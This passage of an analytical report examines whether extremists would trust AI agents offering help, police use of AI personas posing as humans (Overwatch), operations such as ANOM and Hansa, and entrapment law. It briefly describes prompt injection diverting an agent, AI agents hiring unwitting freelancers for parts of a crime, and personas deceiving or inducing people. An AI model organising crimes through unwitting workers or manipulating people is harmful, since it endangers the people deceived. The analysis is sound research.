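Someone who refuses an agent's offer can still use a chatbot or a local model, so B in the decision rule includes only what the agent would add beyond those tools. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorist groups will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and open-source tools. If that is right, most groups will already have a source of advice when an unknown agent makes its offer.

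Suppose that the full value of a helper is 1 and the possible loss is 9, as in the earlier example. If the person has no other source of help, the limit on q is 10 per cent. If a local model already supplies four fifths of the help, B falls to 0.2, and the limit becomes

0.2 / (0.2 + 9) ≈ 2.2 per cent

The person should then refuse if more than about one such agent in 46 (2.2 per cent) is false. Even the strongest sign in the earlier example, which lowered q from 30 to 2.3 per cent, would no longer be quite enough. As local models improve, an unknown agent has to offer more to be worth the risk.

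The figure of four fifths is invented, and the true share depends on what the person lacks. A local model can supply information and plans, but it can't send money or provide contacts. Some of Errai's contacts needed partners with other skills, and Lutchman needed $40 for his supplies. For people like these, an agent with funds and contacts might be worth nearly as much as a human handler. If B is 0.8, the limit is about 8 per cent.

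Recognition is harder for an agent to give. Sturdivant seems to have wanted ISIS to accept him as one of its own, and a machine with no organisation behind it can't offer that. If the agent claims to speak for ISIS, the recipient has to decide whether to believe it, as with any human stranger. Chail's case shows that some people value a machine's approval in itself, but they can get that from their own chatbot.

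### Which signs would still mean anything

Even if the recipient were certain that a contact was an AI, they would not know whose side it was on, because a security service can run an AI agent too. That certainty would therefore not change q.

AI also weakens one of the few signs that worked on the forums, the years of posting behind a long-standing account. An AI system can keep up many conversations at once, in many languages. In the earlier example, a sign given by 90 per cent of genuine contacts and 5 per cent of impostors reduced q from 30 to 2.3 per cent. If cheap AI lets 60 per cent of impostors give the same sign, q falls only to

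(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 22 per cent

This is far above the 10 per cent limit. The damage would extend beyond AI agents to human handlers who rely on patience to prove themselves, because an AI persona posing as a human can put in the same months of conversation.

The romance-baiting operations suggest how much of this work AI could take over. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff did the early work of contacting victims and winning their trust, mostly with scripted text that Gressel and colleagues consider easy to automate. The syndicates had not yet handed all of it to AI, because trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models. A security service pays its officers salaries, so it would probably save money sooner. The syndicates also gave the final stage, when the victim hands over large sums, to their most experienced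 people, and thought it too important for AI. If the syndicates don't yet trust AI at the decisive moment, a cautious plotter may not either.

A high starting value of q is another obstacle. Extremists have read about many stings, and there is hardly any public evidence of genuine rogue agents offering help to people like them. A cautious person might suppose that four out of five such offers come from the state, which puts q at 80 per cent. Even the strong sign from the earlier example would then lower q only to about 18 per cent. An offer might also come from a fraudster, but losing money is much less serious than going to prison, so someone mainly worried about fraud might risk a small payment where someone worried about the police would not.

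Some signs would still be hard for an impostor to produce. An agent could prove itself by doing something that a lawful service would never permit, but outsiders don't know exactly what services permit, and a service can sometimes fake the act or the news of it. An introduction from someone the recipient already knows and trusts would be stronger evidence, but the agent would then no longer really be anonymous.

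### Why some people might prefer a machine

An AI agent may also do better than a human stranger, because it can answer at any hour and keep up a friendly conversation for months, while a human handler sleeps, gets bored and has other recruits. Participants in Gressel and colleagues' experiment praised the AI partner as a good listener that was interested in everything they said. For someone who spends most of his time alone, that attention may be worth having even if he doubts that the agent can help with anything else. Loneliness would then raise B even when a local model supplies all the practical advice. But a local model can also provide company, so the agent's advantage may be smaller than it looks.

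An agent also has no friends to confide in and no prison sentence to bargain over. A human contact can be genuine at first and later give evidence in exchange for leniency. Suppose that 5 per cent of human contacts work for the police from the start, and that another 10 per cent of the genuine ones would testify after an arrest. The chance of betrayal is then

1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5 per cent

A plotter who will tolerate at most a 10 per cent risk of betrayal should refuse the human contact. If 8 per cent of AI agents were false and none of the others could ever testify, he should accept an AI agent, even though it is more likely than a human contact to be false at the start. Someone who has seen friends turn informant might find this argument persuasive.

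Extremists have reasons to distrust even a genuine AI agent. Its messages are a complete record, and police who find the computer it runs on may recover every word, which is often better evidence than a witness's memory. In the Sagha case, the recorded conversation was the core of the complaint. A genuine agent may also have a human operator, whom the police can arrest and who can hand over everything. Others can also take control of an agent without arresting anyone. Krook describes prompt injection, in which a third party diverts an agent from its task by placing instructions in material it reads. An agent that was genuine last month may be working for someone else today, with no change in tone to warn the extremist.

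Some people may still feel that a machine is neutral. Yasseri and colleagues review decades of research on human-computer interaction, which has found that people are polite to computers and reciprocate with them even when they know that they are dealing with one. People may also think the conversation is private, as Chail perhaps did, when someone is reading it. These beliefs could lower the value of q that people act on, which determines whether they cooperate, without lowering its true value.

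The people most likely to trust an agent for these reasons are probably those who would already confide in a human stranger. An agent could reach many more of them than a person could, because it can hold many conversations at once. It is less clear how an agent would gain the trust of more cautious people, who have more reason to doubt an unknown agent than an unknown person and less need of its help.

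### Workers who do not know the purpose

An agent may not need an extremist's trust if it can hire someone else. Krook argues that AI agents will soon be able to organise crimes by hiring people on platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork, where customers pay freelancers for single jobs. The agent would divide the plan into jobs and tell each worker only what that job required, so the workers might never learn that they were taking part in a crime. In law, someone who unknowingly carries out part of a crime is an "innocent agent", and Krook expects a worker's liability to depend mainly on what they knew.

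Simple tools for such hiring exist. The platform RentAHuman lets AI agents advertise jobs to people, such as taking a photograph, attending a meeting or surveying a high school in Haiti. In February 2026 an agent offered to pay anyone who would meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Krook concedes that the site is opaque, that some users call it a scam and that many are experimenting or joking. The platform shows that an agent can give a stranger a physical errand, but it falls far short of showing that an agent could organise a serious crime through people who suspect nothing.

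A worker who takes an ordinary job doesn't consider whether the client is an informant. In the decision rule, B is the fee and L, as far as the worker can see, is a wasted afternoon. Fear of stings doesn't protect against this, because it affects only people who know they have something to hide. The men who burned the London warehouse for money, by contrast, knew they were committing arson.

This method avoids the recruit's distrust, but it has its own weaknesses. It suits only tasks that look harmless on their own, and the more a plan depends on an obviously violent or illegal act, the sooner it needs someone who understands and accepts that act. The agent also needs a way to pay, and Krook assumes a user has supplied card details or a login. The platform may keep a record of every job. A worker who becomes suspicious has no loyalty to the agent and has done nothing knowingly wrong, so he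 can report the client the same day, whereas an extremist may hesitate to go to the police because he has incriminated himself.

### The agent's risk that its contact is an officer

A genuine AI agent, like a human handler, risks approaching an undercover officer or an informant instead of an extremist. Hussain and al-Sudani had years of experience among jihadists, but both failed to recognise informants from their messages. An agent would also have only text to go by, and there is little reason to think it would be better at detecting someone trained to sound convincing.

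A mistake may cost an agent very little. A system that nobody controls can lose its accounts, its money and perhaps the computer it runs on, but nobody goes to prison for it. A terrorist group that runs an agent from a distant country is in much the same position as a virtual planner there. Such an agent can accept a high q and approach large numbers of people, some of whom will report it. Suppose that 5 per cent of the people it contacts are officers or informants, or would tell the police. If it contacts 10 people, the chance that at least one reports it is about 40 per cent. With 50 people it is

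1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92 per cent

This means a genuine agent may be nearly as dangerous to the recruit as a false one. Police who have talked to the agent for weeks may learn who else it is helping, or pose as the partner it recommends, as an informant did after al-Sudani introduced him to Jalloh. In the decision rule, q should therefore include genuine agents that the police have already deceived as well as agents that the state runs.

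## How security services could pose as AI agents

Besides deceiving an AI agent that someone else runs, police could run their own agent or have an officer pose as one. The public evidence is much stronger for some of these deceptions than for others.

| Who writes the messages | What the account claims to be | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An officer | An AI agent | No known police case |
| A state-run AI system | A human being | American police have bought such a product |
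| A state-run AI system | A rogue AI agent | No known case |

An officer could pose as an AI agent the way researchers do in "Wizard of Oz" experiments, where a hidden person types the replies of a computer that participants believe is working by itself. The disguise would add little to most stings, because the officer would still have to write every message and could no longer welcome a lonely ISIS supporter as a brother. It would make sense mainly against plotters who prefer dealing with machines, for instance because they think a machine can't testify against them.

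A state-run AI could probably pose as a rogue agent with existing technology, and a security service may have secretly tried this. But there is no sign yet that many plotters are looking for such an agent. A service that wants arrests can use the more familiar method of posing as an ISIS member.

### The Rahman case

Naa'imur Rahman, a 20-year-old from north London, wanted to bomb the gates of Downing Street and kill the prime minister, Theresa May. An uncle who had joined ISIS in Syria had encouraged him to attack Britain before dying in a drone strike in 2017. That year Rahman confided in an FBI agent who posed online as an ISIS official. The agent put him in touch with people from MI5, Britain's domestic security service, who also posed as ISIS members. Rahman eventually met an undercover police officer in person. In November 2017 he collected a jacket and a rucksack that he believed contained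 explosives, and police arrested him soon afterwards. A jury convicted him in July 2018 of preparing acts of terrorism, and the judge sentenced him to life with a minimum term of 30 years.

Each false contact vouched for the next, so Rahman may have felt that he was dealing with an organisation. An AI system could have written many of the online messages, including those from several invented members at once, but it could not have met him or handed over a rucksack. The in-person meetings also gave prosecutors some of their strongest evidence, because Rahman had to turn up and take what he thought was a bomb. AI would therefore save the most work early in such a case, when a service is still finding out whether someone is serious.

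Rahman wanted help from ISIS, which his uncle had joined. His case is good evidence that a state can imitate a known organisation online, but weaker evidence that a plotter would accept an AI agent with no organisation behind it.

### ANOM and Hansa

In two other operations, the police ran a whole service that criminals believed was independent. ANOM was an encrypted phone service for organised criminals. In 2018, an informant who was developing it offered it to the FBI, hoping for a lighter sentence, and then supplied the phones to distributors whom criminals already trusted. The FBI and the Australian Federal Police arranged for a copy of every message to reach the authorities. By June 2021, when they ended the operation, criminals in more than 100 countries had used over 12,000 of the phones and sent about 27 million messages. Police around the world announced more than 800 arrests.

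Hansa was a drug market on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach with software hiding their location. Dutch police secretly took it over in June 2017 and ran it for almost four weeks. In early July the American authorities and their partners shut down AlphaBay, then the largest such market. Many of its users moved to Hansa while the police controlled it, and Europol reported an eightfold rise in new members.

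ANOM also grew quickly after the police moved against a rival, Sky Global, in March 2021. People who had lost a service they relied on needed a replacement and did not wait for proof that it was safe. Extremists could adopt an AI agent in the same way if companies became much better at shutting them out of mainstream chatbots, although many of them could use local models instead.

But neither service had to persuade anyone to commit a crime. Criminals used ANOM to talk to each other and Hansa to trade with each other, and the police mostly watched. An AI agent takes part in the conversation, so it can influence what the other person says and does. Almost everyone who bought an ANOM phone had something to hide, which is not true of the people a persona might approach on social media.

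### Overwatch

Massive Blue, a New York company, already sells police departments a product called Overwatch, which provides AI personas that pose as humans. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* described it in April 2025, based on internal documents, contracts and messages obtained through public records requests. According to the company's presentation, police can use the personas to talk to suspects over text and social media. Overwatch also scans social media for people who might be worth approaching.

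The personas have detailed backstories, their own accounts and AI-generated profile pictures. Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here (Lock and Code S06E09)* (2025) introduces two of them, a lonely, divorced activist called Heidi and a shy teenager called Jason. A third is a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, whose parents came from Yemen. She supposedly speaks the right dialect of Arabic and can use the encrypted app Signal, according to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*. All of them pose as human, and none of the published descriptions mentions a persona that admits to being a machine.

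Massive Blue lists border security, school safety and human trafficking among the uses of Overwatch, and also mentions "college protesters" and "radicalized" activists in its materials. Overwatch is a precedent for the method, but there is no public example of a department using it against someone who was planning a terrorist attack.

The best-known customer is Pinal County in Arizona. Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI Personas Go Undercover for Cops Online*, a commentary based on WIRED's version of the investigation, reports that the county used an anti-human-trafficking grant to pay for a $360,000 contract covering up to 50 personas. Criminal Legal News puts the cost at nearly half a million dollars and does not explain the difference. When Kevin Cavanaugh, a member of the county's board of supervisors, asked how the programme worked, the chief deputy told him the details were "essentially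 trade secrets".

404 Media reported in April 2025 that Overwatch had not led to any known arrests by the summer of 2024. Criminal Legal News reported that the Pinal County sheriff's office had made no arrests with Overwatch after six months of use, although the office was following a lead in an arson case. There still seems to be no public case of Overwatch leading to an arrest. In August 2026 a company was still offering AI personas to departments across the country, and WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) discussed what they might mean for free speech.

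This may mean the product doesn't work, but there are other explanations. Investigations take time, and a department might use a persona to find a suspect and then build the case from other evidence. Criminal Legal News asks whether police would treat a persona as a confidential informant and fail to mention that an AI had produced the lead. It says a Florida department did this with a phone-tracking device. If police did the same with Overwatch, it could lead to an arrest without anyone outside the department knowing it had been used.

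The public records leave many questions open. The 404 Media reporter Jason Koebler asked the county for contracts, rules on use, privacy assessments and reports of any cases involving the product. Koebler's *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*, the published correspondence, shows that the county released mostly emails in August and September 2024. Koebler appealed because presentations and attachments were missing. The county asked him to identify them and closed the request when it received no answer, so official secrecy was not the only reason the records are incomplete. A second request, Koebler's *Massive Blue (Cochise County Sheriff's Office)*, produced 83 pages from a neighbouring part of the state, some of them possibly duplicates. The page count shows that the office dealt with or discussed the company, but not that it ever used a persona.

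### What AI would change

Cost would probably change the most. If an officer costs $120,000 a year and can keep up 20 conversations at once, each conversation costs $6,000 a year. If an AI system charges one cent per reply and sends 30 replies a day, a year of conversation costs about $110. These numbers are invented, and police may actually pay much more. Pinal County's contract works out at $7,200 per persona if the county used all 50 personas, though one persona can talk to many people.

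Reading the conversations would still take a lot of work. If a persona exchanged 270 messages with each of 100,000 people, it would produce 27 million messages, as many as ANOM did in its existence. Another AI system could sort them, but an officer would still have to read the important ones before anyone decided to search a house or make an arrest.

AI could also relieve the shortage of officers who write convincingly in a particular language or dialect. But an undercover officer also has to know the movement's quarrels, heroes and jokes. Massive Blue claims that a persona speaks Yemeni Arabic, but a Yemeni might not find the persona convincing.

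A security service can sustain a conversation as long as the one in the Sagha case with only a few suspects. With AI, it could keep thousands of conversations open in case someone became dangerous later. It could also resume contact with people who had lost interest, including people who would otherwise have left extremism.

Finally, an AI system can record everything it sends and receives. A complete transcript would show who first mentioned a weapon or a target, which the complaints in the Sagha and Turtle Island cases leave unclear. This could protect a suspect as well as help a prosecutor. But the record is useful only if the police keep all of it and nobody can alter it. Criminal Legal News notes that it is unknown whether Overwatch's logs are tamper-proof, or whether detectives can leave parts out. Officers' instructions to the AI would matter too, because a transcript doesn't show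 whether they told the persona to keep bringing up violence.

### Why most flagged people would not be plotters

If conversations were cheap to run, a service could approach people it has no particular reason to suspect. Plotters are very rare, so most of the people it then flagged would be harmless, even if its persona accurately distinguished plotters from other people.

Suppose that a persona contacts 100,000 people, of whom 10 are planning an attack. It draws incriminating words from 9 of the 10. It also draws them from 0.5 per cent of the other 99,990, or about 500 people who are boasting, joking or humouring a stranger. The police now have about 509 names, and the share of plotters among them is

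9 / 509 ≈ 1.8 per cent

In this invented example, the persona misses only one plotter and wrongly lists only one in 200 harmless people. Few real detection methods are that accurate. Even so, more than 98 per cent of the people on the list are harmless, because harmless people far outnumbered plotters to begin with.

The list might still be worth having. If investigators spent 40 hours on each name, they would need about 20,000 hours, or a year's work by 12 officers. Many governments would gladly commit that much time to stop nine attacks. But the police would not know in advance that the list contained nine plotters, and the same officers could be following other leads. The greater danger is that a prosecutor treats the words alone as proof, since each of the 509 people did say something incriminating.

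Persistence would make the list worse. Suppose that the persona talks to everyone for a year, and that each month a harmless person has a 0.5 per cent chance of saying something incriminating. Over twelve months that chance grows to

1 − 0.995^12 ≈ 5.8 per cent

The persona would then flag about 5,800 harmless people. Even if it also flagged all ten plotters, they would make up less than 0.2 per cent of the total.

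A service can do better by choosing whom to approach. Suppose it contacts only 1,000 people who have threatened violence online, and that 6 of the 10 plotters are among them. At the original rates, it would flag five or six plotters and about five harmless people, so about half of those flagged would be plotters. However, people who post threats are also more likely to say something rash to a persona. If 5 per cent of the harmless ones did, the service would flag about 50 of them, and the share of plotters would fall to about 10 per cent. The service would also never contact the four plotters who had not threatened violence online.

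The value of a persona therefore depends heavily on how the police choose its targets, and none of the documents that 404 Media saw explained how Overwatch chooses them. Just Security describes existing tools for monitoring social media as relatively rudimentary, despite their sellers' claims. It also reports that few American police departments restrict undercover accounts, and that many let officers watch people online without a clear reason or supervision. Under rules like these, police could adopt the wide approach in the first example more easily than the narrow one.

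### Distrust as a deliberate policy

A service might benefit from its personas even if they never caught anyone. If extremists knew that the state ran some of the agents offering them help, they might avoid all such agents, including any genuine ones.

Hegghammer made the general argument for this in his talk at Yale. He called sowing distrust cost-effective and "much cheaper than individually tracking everyone", the Yale Daily News reported. He also said that agents posing as jihadists had drawn well-known forum members into plots, and that the members' arrests had alarmed recruiters. The arrests therefore affected people the police had never contacted.

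The decision rule helps explain why distrust could be easy to create. Someone might accept at most a 10 per cent chance that an agent is false. If there are 100 genuine agents, a service needs to run only 12 false ones to exceed that limit, because they would make up 10.7 per cent of the total. If the limit is 1 per cent, two false agents are enough. Extremists can't count the agents, so their estimate depends on what they hear, and one well-publicised case might raise it more than a dozen agents that nobody knows about.

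An FBI agent wrote in a sworn statement that one goal of the ANOM operation was to shake confidence in the whole industry of encrypted phones for criminals. The Dutch police similarly wanted users of the Hansa market to wonder who was running the next one.

After AlphaBay and Hansa closed, Rolf van Wegberg and Thijmen Verburgh looked for their sellers on Dream Market, the main market that remained. They reported in *Lost in the Dream?* (2018) that many sellers from AlphaBay, which the authorities had simply shut down, moved there and carried on. Hansa sellers were more likely to stay away, or to return under a new identity and lose their reputation. The researchers saw this as an early sign that the method used on Hansa worked better than earlier closures. They could not always tell whether a seller had left or returned, though, because a seller who changes his identity thoroughly looks the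 same as one who has retired.

In *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (2020), ElBahrawy and colleagues used records of Bitcoin payments to examine 24 unexpected closures of dark-web markets. Some were police operations and others were frauds by the people running the market. In every case, users moved quickly to other markets. The Hansa operation may have seriously harmed individual sellers without reducing the drug trade for long.

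It is hard to say how far this applies to extremists and AI agents. A drug seller needs customers every week, so he has a strong reason to come back, while a plotter may need help only once and can give up more easily. The plotter may also fear prison more, since he faces a longer sentence than many small dealers. But the sellers had a lot of experience judging risk, and someone like Sturdivant, who allegedly named his target to a stranger within weeks, might not notice a campaign to sow distrust at all.

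The two aims also conflict, because a service needs a plotter to trust its agent in order to catch him, but to distrust all agents in order to be deterred. With ANOM and Hansa, the police dealt with this by keeping the operation secret until the end and then announcing it as widely as possible. A service could do the same with a false rogue agent, but each announcement would make the next operation harder.

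### Lost leads and colliding personas

When distrust keeps a plotter from talking to a police persona, the police lose a chance to stop him. If a security service runs half of all the agents that offer help, a plotter who stays away is equally likely to have escaped arrest or missed real help. Deterring him is a clear gain only if he then gives up the plot. He might instead use a model on his own computer or act alone, as others have done in response to infiltration. Campaigns to spread distrust affect cautious people most, so the police would keep finding careless plotters but lose track of the more careful ones.

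Efstathios Kalyvas, who directed the Yale programme that hosted Hegghammer's talk, said the internet could be an important first point of contact between jihadists and recruits. This is a reason to disrupt such contacts, but it also gives the police an interest in observing them.

Security services might also investigate each other's accounts by mistake, as the FBI has already done. AI would make this more common because each service could run many more accounts. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts in an online community are personas run by different agencies, and each persona approaches 200 accounts at random. On average, 20 of those would be other personas. Two personas could discuss an attack for months, and each would produce a transcript that looked like evidence of a plot. A shared list of personas would prevent this, but a leak would expose all of them, and foreign services might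 refuse to contribute.

Personas could also make a community look more violent than it is. Members who saw hundreds of accounts calling for attacks might conclude that most of the movement agreed, even if the police had written many of the messages. Distrust would also spread to lawful groups. A student who learns that police departments can buy a fake "college protester" persona has reason to be wary of new members, even if no one in the group has considered breaking the law.

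### Creating the intent it was meant to find

An AI persona that can gain a plotter's confidence may also be able to change someone's mind. Gressel and colleagues' AI agent was more persuasive than its human counterparts, and Chail's chatbot encouraged his plan. An officer may notice that a lonely 18-year-old is agreeing with everything to keep the conversation going, but an AI system told to find out whether he is dangerous may keep asking questions, and those questions may give him ideas.

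Commercial incentives could make this worse. A company that sells personas has a reason to advertise how many suspects they find. If engineers adjusted a persona to elicit more incriminating statements, the count could rise because the persona got better at detecting plotters, or because it got better at talking other people into saying such things.

A small effect would matter at this scale. Suppose the persona in the earlier example leads one in 10,000 harmless people to start planning an attack. Among 99,990 people, that is about ten new plotters, as many as there were before the persona contacted anyone. If the police arrested all twenty, the operation would look twice as successful as one that had found only the original ten. If they missed even one of the new plotters, they would have created a new danger. The transcripts might show which plotters had changed during the conversation,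 but only if someone compared what each person said at the beginning and at the end.

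## Entrapment law and the limits on AI stings

Courts have long dealt with the danger that an undercover operation creates the crime it was meant to detect. American federal courts look mainly at whether the accused was disposed to commit the crime before the state approached him, while English and Canadian courts look mainly at what the police did. The leading cases all concern human officers, so lawyers would have to apply them to an AI persona by analogy.

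### Jacobson and the question of disposition

Under American federal law, if the government induced a crime, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused was disposed to commit it before agents first approached him. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). In 1984 Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, ordered from a bookshop two magazines containing photographs of nude boys. This was legal at the time, but Congress changed the law within three months, and postal inspectors then found his name on the bookshop's mailing list.

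From January 1985, two government agencies wrote to Jacobson in the name of five invented organisations and a pen pal. Several of the organisations claimed to defend sexual freedom or oppose censorship. The pen pal was an inspector who used "mirroring", reflecting whatever interests the other person expressed. Jacobson stopped writing to the pen pal after two letters. More than two years after the first mailing, he ordered an illegal magazine from one of the invented organisations, and agents arrested him. In his house they found only the two earlier magazines and what the government had sent him.

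The court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. He was disposed to break the law by the time he placed the order, but the prosecution had not shown that this disposition was independent of the government's attention. His earlier, lawful purchase proved little. If agents had simply offered him the magazine and he had promptly ordered it, he would have had almost no defence, because quick acceptance is evidence of disposition.

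A suspect who names a target within days therefore has a much weaker claim of entrapment than one who agrees to something after a year of conversation. The question of predisposition is most pressing when the suspect is a teenager and the contact is long. Michael Teekaye, who tried to join ISIS, was reportedly in contact with a covert FBI employee from the age of 16. He pleaded guilty, but if he had claimed entrapment at trial, the jury would have had to consider under Jacobson what he was disposed to do before that contact began.

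### Ordinary opportunities in England

Entrapment is not a defence in England, but a judge who finds entrapment can order a stay, which stops the prosecution even if the accused is guilty and could have a fair trial. The leading case is the House of Lords' decision in *R v Looseley* (2001), in which an undercover officer contacted a man, agreed a price and obtained heroin from him three times. Lord Nicholls suggested asking whether the police did no more than present the accused with an "unexceptional opportunity" to commit a crime. He also warned against "virtue-testing", in which the police tempt people at random to see who gives in. Lord Hutton accepted that an officer may have to ask a drug dealer several times, because dealers don't offer drugs to strangers.

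The Court of Appeal's *Ali Syed, R. v* (2018) applied this test to an online terrorism sting. From April to September 2016, MI5 officers posing as a jihadist called Abu Yusuf messaged Haroon Syed, a young man in Britain. In their first recorded conversation, Syed asked whether his contact could get "the gear". Over the following months he kept asking for a gun or a bomb, applied for a loan to pay for one, and looked up crowded places in London. When Abu Yusuf proposed introducing him to a supplier, Syed replied that he worried the man "might be fed". A month later, he met another officer playing Abu Yusuf.

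Syed pleaded guilty and received a life sentence with a minimum term of sixteen and a half years. His lawyers argued that other people had groomed him online before 13 April, the date of the first message in evidence, and then passed him on to Abu Yusuf. A psychiatrist had called him an "easy target for recruitment". The court found no arguable case of entrapment. Syed had usually made contact first and had pressed the officers for weapons, and his own words showed he already had an attack in mind.

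The court considered the period before 13 April irrelevant. Syed had given no evidence about it, and the prosecution had a continuing duty to disclose anything that might help him. At his lawyers' request, the trial judge had held a private hearing about disclosure and ordered no further disclosure. The court's view is reasonable if nobody working for the state had spoken to Syed earlier, but the public has to trust the prosecution and the judge about that.

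### The "essentially passive" investigator

Syed's lawyers wanted the court to apply a standard from the European Court of Human Rights that they saw as stricter. In that court's *Case of Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), two police officers asked a man to supply drugs. The authorities had no good reason to suspect him, no judge supervised the operation, and he had no more drugs on him than the officers had requested. The European court concluded that the officers had not confined themselves to investigating in an "essentially passive manner", and that the man had not had a fair trial.

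The European Court of Human Rights later found incitement in the case of a Lithuanian prosecutor who at first refused a bribe but accepted it after repeated offers. The court said in that judgment that the prosecution must prove there was no incitement, unless the allegation is wholly improbable. In a German case, it criticised the police for approaching a man because he was a good friend of their suspect.

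The Court of Appeal saw no real conflict with English law. It reasoned that "essentially passive" cannot mean that officers may only watch, since that would rule out even a test purchase of drugs. The judges conceded that the two systems may differ on the burden of proof, but thought Syed would have lost under either rule.

### Reasonable suspicion in Canada

Canadian law recognises two kinds of entrapment. In the first, the police offer someone an opportunity to commit a crime without reasonable suspicion about that person or about a precisely defined place. In the second, they have grounds for suspicion but go on to induce the crime.

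The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Ahmad* (2020) dealt with the first kind. Police called two phone numbers after getting unverified tips that they belonged to drug dealers. The court held that police must have suspicion before they make an offer, and can't use what the person says afterwards to justify it. In a drug case, police make an offer when they ask a question to which answering "yes" would itself be a crime. Javid Ahmad said enough to confirm the tip before the officer asked for drugs, so the court upheld his convictions. The officer asked Landon Williams too early, so the court stayed the proceedings against him by five votes to four.

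National Magazine's *Forming reasonable suspicion* quotes the majority judges' concern that technology lets police reach many more people remotely than they could on a street, and invent identities to a degree that would be impossible in a public place.

Two years later, the Supreme Court of Canada applied the Ahmad test to a website in Ramelson. Police near Toronto had posted adverts for sexual services in the escort section of a site, then revealed during the conversation that the supposed seller was a minor. They arrested 104 men in 20 days of operation. The court held that an entire website will rarely be a precise enough place, and that judges must also consider how many people an operation affects, its effect on privacy and free expression, and whether a less intrusive method was available. But it found no entrapment, because the police had focused on a particular type of advert in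 one section.

A lower court had noted that the overwhelming majority of activity in that section did not involve minors. The inspector in charge also knew that some of those who replied were looking only for adults. When the police suspect a place, they can therefore approach many people there whom they have no reason to suspect.

| | Main question | Who usually decides | Who has to prove it | Result if the claim succeeds |
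|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Did the state induce the crime, and was the accused already disposed to commit it? | A jury | The prosecution must prove disposition | Acquittal |
| England | Did the state do more than offer an ordinary opportunity? | A judge | The accused | The prosecution stops |
| Canada | Did the police lack reasonable suspicion, or induce the crime? | A judge | The accused | The prosecution stops |
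| European Court of Human Rights | Did the police incite the crime? | The Strasbourg judges, after the national courts | The prosecution, unless the claim is wholly improbable | A finding that the trial was unfair |

### A bomb plot, a kidnapping plot and a boy of 13

The second Canadian rule decided the case of John Nuttall and Amanda Korody, who tried to bomb the provincial legislature in British Columbia in 2013. The sting lasted five months and involved more than 240 officers, according to Burnaby Now's *RCMP terrorism suspects entrapment a travesty of justice*. A jury found the couple guilty in June 2015, and a judge stayed the case in July 2016. She wrote that the world had enough terrorists without the police creating more out of "marginalized people", as quoted in The Intercept's *Court Throws Out Terrorism Conviction in Canada, Citing Police Entrapment* (2016).

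An appeals court upheld the stay in December 2018. According to Pender Litigation's *Undercover Operation Was "A Travesty of Justice"*, the court accepted that the police had reasonable suspicion but found that they then induced the offences. In a passage quoted in CTV News' *Appeal in terror case dismissed by B.C.'s top court* (2018), one of the judges wrote that the police had known early on that the couple were incapable of an attack and had pushed them to produce a workable plan. In the Syed case, the suspect did the pushing.

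The Australian boy known by the court pseudonym Thomas Carrick was 13 and autistic when his parents asked the police for help with his fixation on ISIS. Police worked with the family, but an undercover officer also began talking to him online and encouraged the fixation. The police charged him with terrorism offences after he turned 14. In 2023 a children's court magistrate in Victoria permanently stayed the case. Combining help with investigation was the mistake, because the officer was undoing what the parents had asked the police to do. An AI persona that approached thousands of troubled teenagers could easily undermine a school's or clinic's efforts to help one of them, unless someone checked.

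The trials over the plot to kidnap Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, show how unpredictable juries can be. The FBI had informants and undercover agents among the plotters, and the defendants said the government had entrapped them. In April 2022 a federal jury acquitted two of the four men on trial and couldn't agree on the others, Adam Fox and Barry Croft. A second jury convicted both in August. In the state courts, juries convicted three other men and acquitted three. Juries don't give reasons, so the acquittals may reflect doubts about individual defendants' parts in the plot rather than a finding of entrapment. A reasoned ruling like the one in Syed is much more useful than a verdict to a police force deciding what an AI persona may say.

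### How often American stings may involve entrapment

In 2015, Jesse Norris and Hanna Grol-Prokopczyk tried to estimate how common entrapment is in American terrorism cases. They coded cases for indicators of entrapment and found about 300 defendants over thirteen years whose cases involved informants or undercover agents. Norris (2019) later wrote in *Explaining the Emergence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Investigations* that about 30 per cent of cases had numerous indicators. Many of the defendants had never expressed support for terrorism before the sting, had sympathised with it but had no plans, or had faced relentless pressure from an informant.

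In later studies, the two researchers found that stings increased after both the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and the 2001 attacks, but that strong entrapment claims increased only after the 2001 attacks. Entrapment claims were also less frequent and less serious in right-wing cases than in stings against Muslims.

Indicators of entrapment do not establish entrapment, because they describe how an operation looked, while the American test depends on what the defendant would have been willing to do without it. A defendant with no record of supporting terrorism, for example, may have kept his views to himself. The estimate also depends on which features the researchers counted as indicators and how many indicators they considered numerous.

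American courts have almost always rejected the entrapment defence. According to Norris, it has influenced acquittals in only a few terrorism cases, and officials treat this record as proof that the stings were legitimate. He objects that judges and juries often take the success of the inducement as evidence that the defendant was already disposed to commit the crime. If they reason this way, they will reject nearly every entrapment claim, including good ones, so the record would be poor evidence of how many people were entrapped. Many other defendants plead guilty, and courts never test whether they were entrapped.

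The case of the Newburgh Four shows how far a sting can go without legally counting as entrapment. An informant offered one of the men, James Cromitie, $250,000 and other rewards. The prosecutors argued that it didn't matter whether the men could or would have attempted an attack on their own, because their willingness to submit to a supposed terrorist made them dangerous. The trial judge thought that "only the government" could have made a terrorist of Cromitie, but the appeals court still rejected his entrapment claim.

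Norris answers that no terrorist recruiter on record has pursued a reluctant and inept person with ever larger rewards, and that researchers have not found any highly active recruiters. The second claim is too strong, since Junaid Hussain, for example, asked Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton to carry out an attack. But Hussain mostly offered advice and approval, so his case is weak support for a sting that offers a fortune.

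Norris also interviewed 37 people, including 24 attorneys and only two former FBI agents, to find out why such stings happen. He presents the problem from the start as one of state misconduct. The interviews are better evidence of which explanations circulate than of how common each one is. Several interviewees said that law enforcement agents believe anyone who goes along with a sting must have been dangerous already. This belief bears directly on AI stings, because an agency that held it would count every extra name an AI persona produced as a success.

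### Who answers for an AI persona's words

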